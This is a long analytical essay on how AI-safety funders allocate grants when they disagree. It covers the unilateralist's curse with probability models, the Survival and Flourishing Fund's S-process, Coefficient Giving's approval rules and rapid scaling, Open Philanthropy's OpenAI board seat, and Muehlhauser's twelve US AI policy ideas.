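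A funder who ranks goals by how widely experts support them will also tend to favour weak versions of strong ideas, such as incident reporting without penalties or a pause with no one assigned to decide when it begins. The easiest way to make a proposal acceptable to everyone is to remove whatever someone would object to, and people object most to the parts they expect to have large effects. The funder would learn more by asking supporters on each side how large an effect they expect and how much the proposal could be weakened before they no longer thought it worth the effort.

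## Rules for allocating money when funders disagree

When funders disagree about whether a goal would do harm, the most optimistic one decides if any of them can fund it alone, and the most pessimistic one decides if they all have to agree.

### The unilateralist's curse

When each member of a group can act alone and judges independently whether acting would be good, the group acts too often, because it takes only one person who overestimates the benefits. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse and gives the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many people at the time could have done the same, but Austin went ahead, thinking a few rabbits would do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

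The model assumes that everyone wants the common good and is as likely to underestimate a project as to overestimate it, so this can happen without anyone being selfish or reckless. The problem resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from someone who has overestimated what the item is worth. Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that everyone else at the auction would think the winner might have overpaid.

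Suppose each funder's estimate of a goal is its true value plus a random error. If each of N funders has a chance p of mistaking a harmful goal for a good one, the chance that at least one of them does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose the goal's true value is −1 and funders' errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation 1. A funder backs the goal only if its error is above +1, which happens about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one funder makes this mistake rises with the number of funders, from about 50 percent with four to 82 percent with ten and 97 percent with twenty.

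A unanimity rule has the opposite problem. If the goal has a true value of +1, each funder wrongly rejects it about 16 percent of the time, so at least one of the ten blocks it about 82 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. One of their examples is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes just serve a country's own interests, but others may come from a sincere and unusual estimate of the common good.

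The table compares four rules for the ten funders. The last column assumes that half of all proposed goals are worth −1 and half +1, so perfect judgement would score 0.50.

| Rule | Funds a goal worth −1 | Funds a goal worth +1 | Average value per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one funder can go ahead | 82% | almost 100% | 0.09 |
| One funder, named in advance, decides | 16% | 84% | 0.34 |
| At least six must agree | 0.2% | 98.7% | 0.49 |
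| All ten must agree | almost 0% | 18% | 0.09 |

Majority rule does almost as well as perfect judgement because independent errors tend to cancel out, as in the jury theorem. Letting one funder decide for the whole group is also much better than letting any funder go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a rule under which the tallest person decides, since that person is no more likely to be too optimistic than too pessimistic. When any funder can go ahead, the decision falls to the most enthusiastic one, who is usually too optimistic.

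### Avoiding the curse without a vote

Funders rarely vote together on what to fund, but each can correct for the unilateralist's curse on its own. A funder considering a grant should ask what the goal is probably worth if its own estimate is the highest of any funder's, because that is when its decision makes the difference. Bidders who understand auctions similarly bid less than they think the item is worth.

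This means each funder should require a higher estimate before acting. In an example where projects are as likely to be good as bad, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that two agents should each act only on estimates above 0.54, and four agents only on estimates above 1. If the ten funders in the earlier example all waited for an estimate above 1, the harmful goal would get money about 21 percent of the time instead of 82 percent, and the good one would still get money more than 99 percent of the time. The right threshold depends on how many others could act, which a funder may have to guess.

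A funder can also imagine how a vote among its peers would go, and act only if it expects a majority in favour, without changing its mind about the goal. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought", which separates a funder's beliefs from its actions more sharply than most of the philosophy of disagreement does.

It is less clear who should get a vote, real or imagined. Limiting it to those able to act can bias the result, because people who thought acting was a bad idea may never have become able to do it. This applies strongly to AI governance. A foundation that thinks AI lobbying does harm won't hire anyone to make grants for it, so a poll of funders with AI programmes will leave it out.

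### When the model misleads

The ten funders' errors are independent in the model, but real funders read the same reports and consult the same people. If half of the variance in each error is common to all ten, the chance that at least one backs the harmful goal falls from 82 to about 54 percent, but the chance that six or more back it rises from 0.2 to about 8 percent. Shared errors therefore make solo action less dangerous than the basic model suggests, and majority rule more dangerous. If the errors are identical, all ten funders make the same choice, so every rule in the table gives the same result.

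A funder also needs to know why others haven't funded a project. If nine funders studied it and turned it down, the tenth should worry, but if they never heard of it, their inaction is no evidence. A funder who treated that inaction as nine rejections would pass up good projects because they were new. The funder can find out by asking the others, which takes a few emails.

The harm also depends on how easily people can undo a mistake, and some mistakes, such as leaking a secret, can't be undone. Bostrom and colleagues think the curse is milder for reversible actions, though people still waste resources on undoing them and may not notice the damage in time. If funders could stop a harmful project after a fifth of the damage, letting anyone go ahead would score about 0.42 in the table instead of 0.09.

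Some grants are too small to do much harm or good alone. If a campaign needs money from three of the ten funders before it can start, the harmful goal goes ahead only about 20 percent of the time, and the good one almost always does. Needing several backers works like a vote that no one has to organise. It helps only if the funders judge the goal separately, and a donor who gives because a respected foundation gave first has not made a separate judgement.

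Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the most serious objection, which is historical. Most people with access to the Pentagon Papers presumably thought they shouldn't be leaked, but Daniel Ellsberg leaked them and revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone defying their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes this concession as a reason to reject Bostrom and colleagues' advice.

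Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones. They add that people in the past were often far too deferential, so the unilateralist's curse may have offset that bias. If so, the advice to conform is most useful where people already feel free to act alone. Funders who practise hits-based giving feel very free to act alone, since they expect their best grants to look odd to others.

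But a majority can share a mistaken belief. Suppose a goal is worth +1, and nine of the ten funders hold a false theory that lowers their estimates by 2. Majority rule would fund the goal less than 1 percent of the time, while letting any one funder go ahead alone would fund it about 97 percent of the time. Barry Marshall was in roughly the tenth funder's position among ulcer doctors. So letting funders act alone is most valuable when most experts are wrong for the same reason and a lone funder's mistake would do little harm, as with many research grants.

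### Money for whatever one person is excited about

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, deliberately lets enthusiasts decide. It calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) gives the fullest account of how it works:

1. A small group of "recommenders" reads the applications. For each organisation, every recommender states a marginal value function, meaning how much good each additional dollar would do.
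2. The funder states similar functions for the recommenders, which determine how much money each of them directs.
3. An algorithm gives the recommenders turns. On each turn, some of a recommender's money goes to whatever that recommender values most at that point.
4. The recommenders discuss the results, vote on which topics to discuss further, and revise their figures until the last meeting.
5. The funder makes final adjustments. It can also make grants that the process didn't recommend.

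A hypothetical example shows how much taking turns matters. Suppose one of six recommenders thinks the next dollar to project A would do 12 units of good, while the other five think it would do 3 units of harm. All six agree that a dollar to project B would do 5 units of good. When recommenders take turns, the first recommender's money goes to A first. If the algorithm averaged all six opinions instead, A would score (12 − 15)/6 = −0.5 and get nothing. If it averaged them but counted any expected harm as zero, A would score 2, and might still get money once B had enough. So for goals that might do either good or harm, a system has to record how much harm people expect, not just that they don't want to contribute.

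In 2023 the fund said it had designed the process to favour projects that at least one recommender was excited about, and that the results didn't represent the group's average opinion. Recommenders who objected to a grant couldn't veto it, but they could have the fund publicly mark it as controversial. Nobody did so in that round. This process carries the risk in the first row of the table, which grows with the number of recommenders.

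The Survival and Flourishing Fund has since moved closer to a group judgement by adding a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated participant that uses the average of everyone's value functions (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). This recommender directed $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended in the 2025 round, or about a tenth.

Two grants show the difference between funding by average enthusiasm and funding by a few enthusiastic recommenders. FAR AI, a technical safety group, was due $919,000, of which $676,000 came from the simulated average. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that nobody knows how to build superintelligent AI safely, was due $1,607,000. Of that, $1,561,000 came from the three recommenders in the "Freedom Track" and none came from the average. MIRI's leaders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were recommenders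 in another track and may have had to abstain, which could have lowered MIRI's average. Even so, an organisation that relied on average enthusiasm would have got much less.

But the fund pledged most of MIRI's money, $1,392,000, to match donations from other people, so MIRI had to find outside supporters to collect it. Matching pledges let a single enthusiast start a grant while others partly determine its final size. They work best for organisations that already have many donors, and much less well for an unknown group with an unusual idea.

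The 2026 rules of the Survival and Flourishing Fund also give individuals a lot of power over who gets considered. To be sure of a place in the round, an applicant needs a "Speculation Grant" from a member of a trusted group chosen by Tallinn or an adviser. These grants usually arrive within a month of approval, whereas a full round takes six to eight months. More than 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. Recommenders can add an application that didn't, but they rarely do, so an idea that doesn't appeal to any of these people will probably never reach the algorithm.

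Speculation Grants sometimes exceed what the recommenders later endorse. In 2025 the excess came to $590,000. The Center for AI Safety, for example, had already received $433,911, but the recommenders endorsed only $289,000 in the full process. The first judge may have been too generous, but the recommenders could equally have been too cautious.

### Separate budgets for conflicting outlooks

A funder that is unsure which of several worldviews is right can give each its own budget, an approach Open Philanthropy called worldview diversification. A worldview here is a set of connected beliefs about values and facts, such as those behind longtermism. Staff working under one worldview then choose the best grants by its standards, without having to convince colleagues who hold another.

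Diminishing returns are one reason to split the money. Suppose a funder with $100 million is 60 percent confident in one outlook and 40 percent in another, and money spent on an outlook does good only if that outlook is correct. If x million dollars then does √x units of good, giving everything to the likelier outlook is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 units in expectation. Giving it about $69 million and the other outlook $31 million is worth about 7.2. But if each dollar did as much good as the one before it, the funder should give everything to the likelier outlook, so the case for splitting depends on how quickly good opportunities run out.

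Separate budgets can also pay for projects that undo each other. Suppose one budget could fund a campaign to slow AI down, and the other a campaign to speed it up. Each campaign is worth 10 units under the outlook that favors it and −10 under the other. Either budget could instead fund incident reporting, which would add 4 units under both outlooks. Funding both campaigns gives a total of 10 − 10 = 0 under each outlook, while spending both budgets on reporting gives 8.

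Yet each budget's managers do better, by their own judgment, if they fund their campaign, whatever the other budget funds. If the other budget pays for reporting, the campaign raises their total from 8 to 14. If it pays for the opposing campaign, their own campaign raises their total from −6 to 0. Independent funders are therefore likely to end up paying for opposing campaigns. A single funder that controls both budgets can avoid this, for example by letting each side block a few projects it thinks especially harmful. This restores some veto power, so each side must have too few blocks to use them on everything it dislikes.

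The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a version of separate budgets. In 2026 it planned $10–20 million for its Main Track, which has six recommenders, and $2–4 million each for a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track, which have three recommenders each. Recommenders on the Freedom Track look for ways to avoid concentrations of authority, and those on the Fairness Track look for ways AI could empower disadvantaged people. Separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement have their own recommenders. These categories don't exactly match Muehlhauser's fundamental questions, but they prevent one set of recommenders from deciding how all the money is allocated.

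Actual allocations can depart widely from these budgets. In 2025 the Freedom Track's recommenders directed $13.99 million, more than three times the maximum of their $2–4 million range, while the Fairness Track's recommenders directed $1.8 million, less than their minimum. The Survival and Flourishing Fund explained that recommenders had often crossed the boundaries between tracks. A separate budget protects an unpopular outlook only if the funder keeps to it when another group's proposals look better.

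Coefficient Giving handles its uncertainty about timelines in a related way. One team works out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years, while its other AI teams, organised by topic, hedge across different timelines. The first team can plan for an early arrival without having to win the argument for short timelines each time it proposes a grant.

### Two people at Coefficient Giving

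At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, according to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The organisation also shortened its investigations and cut steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above its funding bar. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million to help him set up an institute for AI safety.

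In the model, if two independent approvals are required, a grant worth −1 passes about 2.5 percent of the time and one worth +1 passes about 71 percent of the time. With four required approvals, these figures fall to under 0.1 percent and 50 percent. Each additional approval gives someone another chance to block a good grant, so an organisation that thinks it has been missing opportunities has good reason to require fewer. If AI may transform the world within a few years, delay can also make a grant much less valuable.

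The rule offers this protection only if the second person forms a separate view. Someone who reads the investigator's summary and trusts it will share most of the investigator's errors, and if they share all of them, the figures return to 16 and 84 percent. Two colleagues may also agree on whether slower AI progress is safer, and if they are both wrong, a second reading won't catch the mistake. When it is unclear whether a grant would do good or harm, it would help if the second person started from the opposite view or had to write down the best case against the grant before approving it.

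Careful procedures inside each organisation reduce the curse but don't remove it when there are several funders. If ten organisations each required two independent approvals, the harmful goal would still find a backer about 22 percent of the time, which is far better than 82 percent.

### When one funder dominates

AI safety funders differ greatly in size. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2026, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund estimates that all its rounds, including those on climate and animals, will distribute a total of $20–40 million. Coefficient Giving may be the only philanthropic funder able to pay for very large projects.

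Having one dominant funder weakens the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic of ten funders can no longer fund a goal that the others reject. But the field also loses the benefit of averaging several judgments. As the second row of the table shows, one judge funds 16 percent of the harmful goals and misses 16 percent of the good ones. Rejected applicants also have nowhere else to apply, so the dominant funder's doubts work much like a veto.

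A dominant funder can also mistake its own influence for agreement. Organisations that depend on it have an incentive to propose what they think it wants. Smaller donors may follow its lead because it has more staff to investigate, and researchers it supports train the next group of advisers. If all of them endorse a goal, an outsider may see agreement among dozens of experts that began as one funder's judgement. Much of the research described earlier on what AI experts think also depended on Open Philanthropy's money.

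That isn't evidence that the research is wrong, but a funder in this position learns more from people who don't rely on it for income, and from grantees who say that a favoured goal was a mistake.

Other funders are trying to reach a wider range of projects. EA Funds, which pools money from effective altruists, announced in 2026 that its Long-Term Future Fund would close and that a new Transformative AI Fund would take over much of its work. The old fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. The new one starts with about $1 million and expects most of its grants to be below $150,000. It plans to accept applications from anyone at any time, on the grounds that funders who decide what should exist and then look for someone to build it will miss projects they never thought of.

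This argument is sound, although EA Funds makes it while asking for donations. Open applications bring in ideas from more people, but a small team still chooses between them. Small grants limit the harm one misjudgement can do, so it is reasonable here to let a single enthusiast decide. The new fund is far too small to rescue a major project that Coefficient Giving has turned down.

### Borrowing from traditional philanthropy

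Some critics think the more basic problem is that AI safety funders rely on informal judgement. Most of these grantmakers learned the job inside the effective altruism movement, and few have made grants elsewhere. Critics also complain that applicants often don't know what standard they have to meet, or why they were turned down. Some of these critics have lost funding themselves, so they know the process first-hand but also have a reason to resent it.

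Many foundations and public agencies already use the recommended methods. The funder announces its goals and budget, and publishes a scoring sheet that gives a set number of points for each criterion. A programme for homeless people, for example, might earn points for the number of apartments it provides and the share of its clients who get health insurance. A panel of independent judges scores every application, and the funder averages the scores and explains its decisions.

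In the earlier model, the average of five independent estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.45 instead of 1, so a five-judge panel would mistake a goal worth −1 for a good one about 1.3 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for one judge. Written criteria also make it easier for outsiders to challenge the funder's priorities.

The weak point of a scoring sheet is deciding what to count. Meetings with legislators are a poor proxy for reducing the risk from AI, unlike apartments, which are a good proxy for helping homeless people. If a law would do harm, a sheet that rewards progress towards passing it will give the most points to the most harmful campaign. For such goals the sheet would need a separate line for the chance that success would be bad, and judges who disagree about fundamental questions would fill in that line very differently. Their scores would at least show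 the funder where they disagree, which one investigator's recommendation can hide.

Funders can reply that much of their work happens before there is an application to score. They suggest new organisations, look for founders, and push applicants to change or enlarge their plans. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on what it can achieve, and scoring panels would use a lot of it. EA Funds accepts part of the criticism, since it promises quarterly reports that explain a sample of its grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already publishes how much each track recommended for each organisation, so outsiders can see whether a grant had wide support or a few enthusiasts.

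Supporters of the proposal would let a grantmaker override the score by explaining in writing why it was misleading. The funder could then still make unusual grants, and it would have a record of which ones were exceptions. After a few years, it could compare the exceptions with the grants that scored well to see whether its staff's enthusiasm had been a better guide than the panel's scores.

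## How Open Philanthropy's commitments changed, 2015 to 2026

When Muehlhauser wrote in 2020 that Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of intermediate goals, the organisation had been making grants related to AI governance for five years. His post lists 37 of these grants, 17 of them from 2020. Open Philanthropy guessed that over 90 percent of the money had supported governance in 22 of the grants and under 35 percent in 11, such as those to 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice on many subjects.

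In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger recalled that this early funding felt highly speculative, and that a lack of talent and strategic clarity held it back. His best example of a success is a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a summer programme that some Stanford students ran as a side project. It became MATS, which now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger picked this example with hindsight, and his wife works at MATS. The example shows that a funder can build a field without knowing what the field should do, but it doesn't show whether the field then does the right things.

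### A board seat at OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) announced a much larger early commitment to a single organisation, $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a young non-profit laboratory. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, was to oversee its work on safety and governance. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this partnership instead.

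Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, though it thought the money would probably do some good too. It wanted to be close to a laboratory that was trying to build transformative AI, because such laboratories would affect where people could do safety research and how seriously others took the risk. It thought that if the technology arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy also found it very hard to plan ten years ahead, so it sought influence before it knew exactly how to use it, expecting that a seat on the board would help it respond to whatever happened.

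Open Philanthropy had some doubt about whether OpenAI's approach would do good or harm. OpenAI had initially stressed distributing AI broadly, which Open Philanthropy thought might reduce the risk or might be the wrong strategy. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers who lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister. It had relied largely on its technical advisers' views when it named OpenAI as one of the two laboratories that best fitted its criteria. The advisers were right about OpenAI's importance, though they were hardly independent.

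Critics objected at once. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, the real benefit to OpenAI was a respected funder's endorsement.

The later dispute is partly about whether the grant sped up OpenAI's progress. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a contributor who had reviewed messages from the time and spoken to Karnofsky thought OpenAI would almost certainly have started without the grant. The contributor thought it would more likely have raised its next funding round before 2019 and set up its for-profit company sooner. A sceptic replied that more money buys more attempts at frontier research, which is like drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1 percent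 chance of producing an impressive model.

On those figures, $30 million would give a laboratory with no other money a 26 percent chance of success (1 − 0.99^30). If the laboratory could already afford 100 draws, the grant would raise its chance from 63 to 73 percent. If it could already afford 1,000, the grant would make almost no difference. OpenAI's original backers had pledged up to $1 billion, so the grant's effect depends on how much of that money OpenAI could have collected. The grant's defender also rejected the comparison with an urn, because they had seen investors fund another AI laboratory based on a good story and some smaller milestones.

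It is even harder to say what the board seat achieved. The same defender said Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but admitted that it's difficult to establish what a director changed. Karnofsky left the board after his wife helped start Anthropic. In November 2023 the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days. Critics take this as proof that the influence Open Philanthropy paid for had little effect when it mattered, and add that the grant encouraged safety-minded people to take jobs at OpenAI. Defenders reply that the dismissal could plausibly have lasted. Others think the grant was reasonable and the mistake was not fighting harder to keep a director who shared Open Philanthropy's concerns.

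Karnofsky said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. He didn't think this was the only consideration, and said that OpenAI had also done good things and set important precedents. People who agree about what happened can therefore still disagree about the grant, depending on how much harm they think faster progress does. Open Philanthropy had promised to ask whether the partnership changed what OpenAI did in concrete ways. That was the right question, but answering it means guessing how OpenAI would have behaved without Karnofsky on its board.

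### Twelve ideas in April 2023

Two years after lamenting the lack of clear goals, Muehlhauser published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023), a list of policies that he guessed would reduce existential risk on balance.

1. Control exports of frontier models, and restrict some kinds of remote access to them.
2. Require security features on advanced chips that could help officials enforce the rules or shut chips down in an emergency.
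3. Track advanced chips, and require a licence to bring large numbers of them together.
4. Track the development of frontier models, and require a licence for it.
5. Make developers protect frontier models from theft, including during training.
6. Make developers test frontier models for safety, and have an independent auditor do some of the evaluation.
7. Fund specific kinds of research on alignment, on how models work internally, and on how to test them.
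8. Fund research on defensive information security.
9. Protect developers from antitrust law when they cooperate on safety and security.
10. Require reports of certain AI incidents, many of which regulators could keep confidential.
11. Clarify when developers are liable for concrete harms, including harms that result from poor security.
12. Create ways to shut down large computing clusters quickly, such as a power switch that isn't connected to a network.

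Some of these ideas depend on others, so a funder can't value each one separately. Muehlhauser thought that security requirements would be hard to apply unless developers needed a licence, and that developers could escape other rules by using chips the government didn't know about. If Congress will never pass a licensing law, a campaign for security requirements may be worth less than it seems.

Much of the post is caveats. Muehlhauser gave his own opinions, not those of Open Philanthropy or of Anthropic, where he was an unpaid board member without shares. None of the ideas had received enough scrutiny or was ready to implement, and many experts opposed each one. Any of them could do more harm than good, even if his general picture of AI was correct. He wrote that the post shouldn't convince anyone, since it left out most of his reasoning.

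He also wrote that "much has changed" since 2021, but did not say what. Public interest clearly had changed, since he published the list after many people asked him for policy ideas following recent advances in AI. He said experts still had not reached a consensus on the policies.

In a note on policies he had left out, he said that a year earlier he had weakly favoured subsidising American chip factories and AI research. Recent analyses had led him to weakly expect such subsidies to do harm, partly because they would probably bring transformative AI sooner. In 2020 he had thought faster development might help or hurt, so by 2023 he was leaning towards an answer to one of his fundamental questions. He added that more analysis could change his mind again.

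He cared more about being able to slow AI progress during a future dangerous period than about slowing it immediately, and he didn't conclude that anything that slows AI is good. He thought most of the twelve ideas would help provide that ability. Licences and shutdown switches give it to a government. A copyright ruling that made training data more expensive would slow developers today, but might not help a government stop a dangerous training run in ten years.

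### What the survey supports

The day after publishing the list, Muehlhauser added an argument for ambitious and thoughtful regulation of AI. He thought it was justified because half of the experts who responded to a survey saw a reasonable chance that AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. He holds this view even though he thinks the United States generally regulates too much and that people underrate the benefits of rapid innovation.

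A copy of the post from 19 April refers only to "experts", so he seems to have specified a little later that he meant those who responded to the survey. The correction matters because worried people may be more likely to answer. If a fifth of those invited had replied, and half of them saw a reasonable chance of disaster, they would make up 10 percent of everyone invited. The true share could then be anywhere from 10 to 90 percent, depending on the views of those who didn't reply.

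The survey would support only part of the argument even if every expert had replied. It is good evidence that many informed people take the risk seriously, and a government doesn't need certainty before it takes precautions. But respondents who fear extinction may think licences wouldn't help prevent it, or that export controls on models would make it more likely. The case for these twelve goals therefore has to rest on evidence about their effects, which Muehlhauser mostly left out.

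People who share his concern have found that part difficult. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh finds near-term policy confusing apart from two recommendations. He warns that some proposals look great at first but fail when one traces their effects through a detailed scenario.

Muehlhauser claimed only that each idea would help in expectation, so the list could be good even if parts of it are wrong. If each of the twelve ideas had an independent 80 percent chance of doing good, the chance that all of them did would be about 7 percent, and two or three would probably do harm. But the chances aren't independent, because all twelve ideas rest on the same view of AI, and many of them could fail together if that view is badly wrong.

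The economist Tyler Cowen objected to several of Muehlhauser's policy ideas in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023). He could accept some of them if officials applied them liberally, but he saw the chip security features as a step towards a surveillance society that would drive a lot of activity underground. He also opposed making suppliers of general-purpose technology liable for how people use it. He asked why Muehlhauser wanted so many new rules while leaving government support for AI research alone. Muehlhauser's note partly answers this, since he had come to doubt such support, but he didn't propose ending it.

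Lizka (2023) reposted the list on a discussion forum as *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy (Luke Muehlhauser)*, and one reader asked whether Open Philanthropy would share its reasoning. Another wanted a detailed post on each idea so that people with different perspectives could criticise it. This was a fair request, because when a funder acts on unpublished reasons, other people can't check them for errors.

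### What became of the ideas

By late 2026 governments and companies had adopted parts of the list, often in weaker forms. The European Union had made incident reporting mandatory, and British and American government institutes were testing some models before release. A proper auditing regime was still a proposal, and according to Anthropic, no leading developer could keep the most capable state hackers out of its systems.

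Licensing made less progress. The American government dropped even the Biden administration's much milder reporting rule, and the export rule of November 2026 covers large concentrations of chips only where they serve Chinese companies. Progress on the antitrust and liability ideas is harder to assess, because a court or regulator could clarify either without a new law. A reader of the forum set up prediction markets on whether the United States would adopt each of the twelve ideas by 2028, which may eventually provide a fuller record.

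Governments have therefore tended to start with reporting and testing and leave out the licences that Muehlhauser thought would make other requirements workable. This fits the earlier finding that experts with different views can agree on precautions more easily than on control over who may build AI. It also means that nobody has tried the policies on his list together, so their fate is a poor test of his judgement. He later cited the chip export controls as an example of concrete progress, though he had left them off the list because he saw both advantages and disadvantages in them.

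Philanthropists can advance a few of the ideas without waiting for a law, for example by directly funding alignment and security research. The reader who wanted more detailed posts also suggested that a well-funded group could design a shutdown system and offer it to AI companies, or subsidise its use. A voluntary system would commit the funder to less than a campaign for a law, and the funder could drop it if it didn't work.

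### A request for proposals from people who disagree

Almost three years after the list appeared, Coefficient Giving was still funding work on what the goals should be. Its *Request for Proposals*, which closed on 25 January 2026, invited work on AI governance in six areas: technical tools for governance, government policy, company policy, international agreements, law, and strategic analysis. One stated purpose of the research grants was to improve the field's strategic clarity. Coefficient Giving described some government policies as possibly valuable but needing more development and debate.

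It expected many strong applicants to hold views quite different from those of its staff, who also disagreed with each other on many points. Open Philanthropy had also said it had no institutional view on AI. This was an example of what Muehlhauser had claimed in 2021, but the disagreement was now among the funder's own staff as well as outside experts.

Several terms of the request suited a funder in that position. Applicants could propose work to show that a popular policy was unwise or unworkable, and they had to identify the main ways their project might do harm. First grants were typically between $200,000 and $2 million a year for one or two years, and could be renewed for larger amounts once there was evidence of success. Starting small lets a funder learn from its own grants, though two years may be too short to see whether a policy idea lowers the risk of catastrophe.

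Coefficient Giving closed the request because it wanted its staff to spend more time finding and filling critical gaps. This requires more strategic clarity than judging whether applications are worth funding, because a funder must decide what a new organisation is for before looking for someone to found it. Berger warned against thinking that the funder has all the answers and grantees are almost subcontractors.

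### Six times as much money in two years

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

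These totals don't separate out governance spending. Technical safety research accounted for $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million the year before, and the rest of the 2025 total covers security and fieldbuilding. *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates from public grant records that Coefficient Giving made 226 AI safety grants in 2025, worth about $400 million, but it doesn't separate governance either. Figures are available for individual governance grants. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*, for example, records $11.5 million over two years for an AI policy think tank. Coefficient Giving said in early 2026 that it expected its governance giving to keep growing, and it later hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

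Coefficient Giving says its understanding of technical safety improved. Berger reported that better AI models had made safety experiments more tractable, so by early 2025 the field no longer lacked useful research approaches; it mainly lacked money and people. Neither he nor the head of AI grantmaking makes a similar claim about governance, or about whether slower progress is safer. In March 2026 Berger wrote that the organisation had no single theory of how to make AI go well and was spreading its money across work that seemed good in many possible futures.

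The main reason it gives for moving faster is urgency. The head of AI grantmaking thinks transformative AI could arrive within a few years, citing rapid technical progress, AI systems that write software largely on their own, and AI companies' revenue. Berger, who had overseen global health grants, had repeatedly half-expected progress to slow, but he changed his mind as people with shorter timelines kept predicting better than he did. He noted, however, that extrapolating from recent growth is also how financial bubbles form.

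Cari Tuna, who with her husband Dustin Moskovitz provides most of the money, described a similar change in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. She came to believe AI safety was urgent by watching the evidence of progress accumulate and trusting the colleagues who knew the subject best, not through any single argument.

Tuna also regrets how slowly her organisation acted on lead poisoning, which it identified in 2019 as a possible cause to fund but set aside while it waited for more data. Lead harms children irreversibly, so the delay clearly did harm. But hardly anyone doubts that removing lead is good. When a policy might do harm, waiting could also prevent a mistake, and short timelines leave less time to notice and reverse one.

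Coefficient Giving's other reason is that it expects new donors. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so it wants them to grow now in order to use later donations well. The bulletin's figures suggest that other donors are arriving. Coefficient Giving provided nearly three-quarters of the money counted in the bulletin for 2025, and would provide a little over half in 2026 if every forecast came true. One new donor, the OpenAI Foundation, owns a large stake in OpenAI and might give $250 million.

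Having more money can change what a funder supports, even if the funder learns nothing new. The funder in the earlier example, with a bar of 25 units, could accept at most a 15 percent chance of harm. If having more money led it to lower its bar to 20 units, it could accept 20 percent. Coefficient Giving hasn't said it is lowering its bar, and it expects to keep turning down many good proposals. Still, a rise in spending doesn't necessarily mean that a funder has become more confident about particular goals.

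The speed of the increase also suggests that new answers to the fundamental questions didn't cause it. In March 2026 Berger thought that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because creating new organisations takes so much staff time. By August the organisation was on course to almost triple its AI giving, after shortening its investigations and requiring fewer approvals.

Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who were among the people there who had studied those questions longest, all left in 2025. Berger was glad that other organisations could now support such research, but found that a large gap remained between a good theoretical paper and a plan for spending money. He called rebuilding a research team to close that gap a potential priority for 2026.
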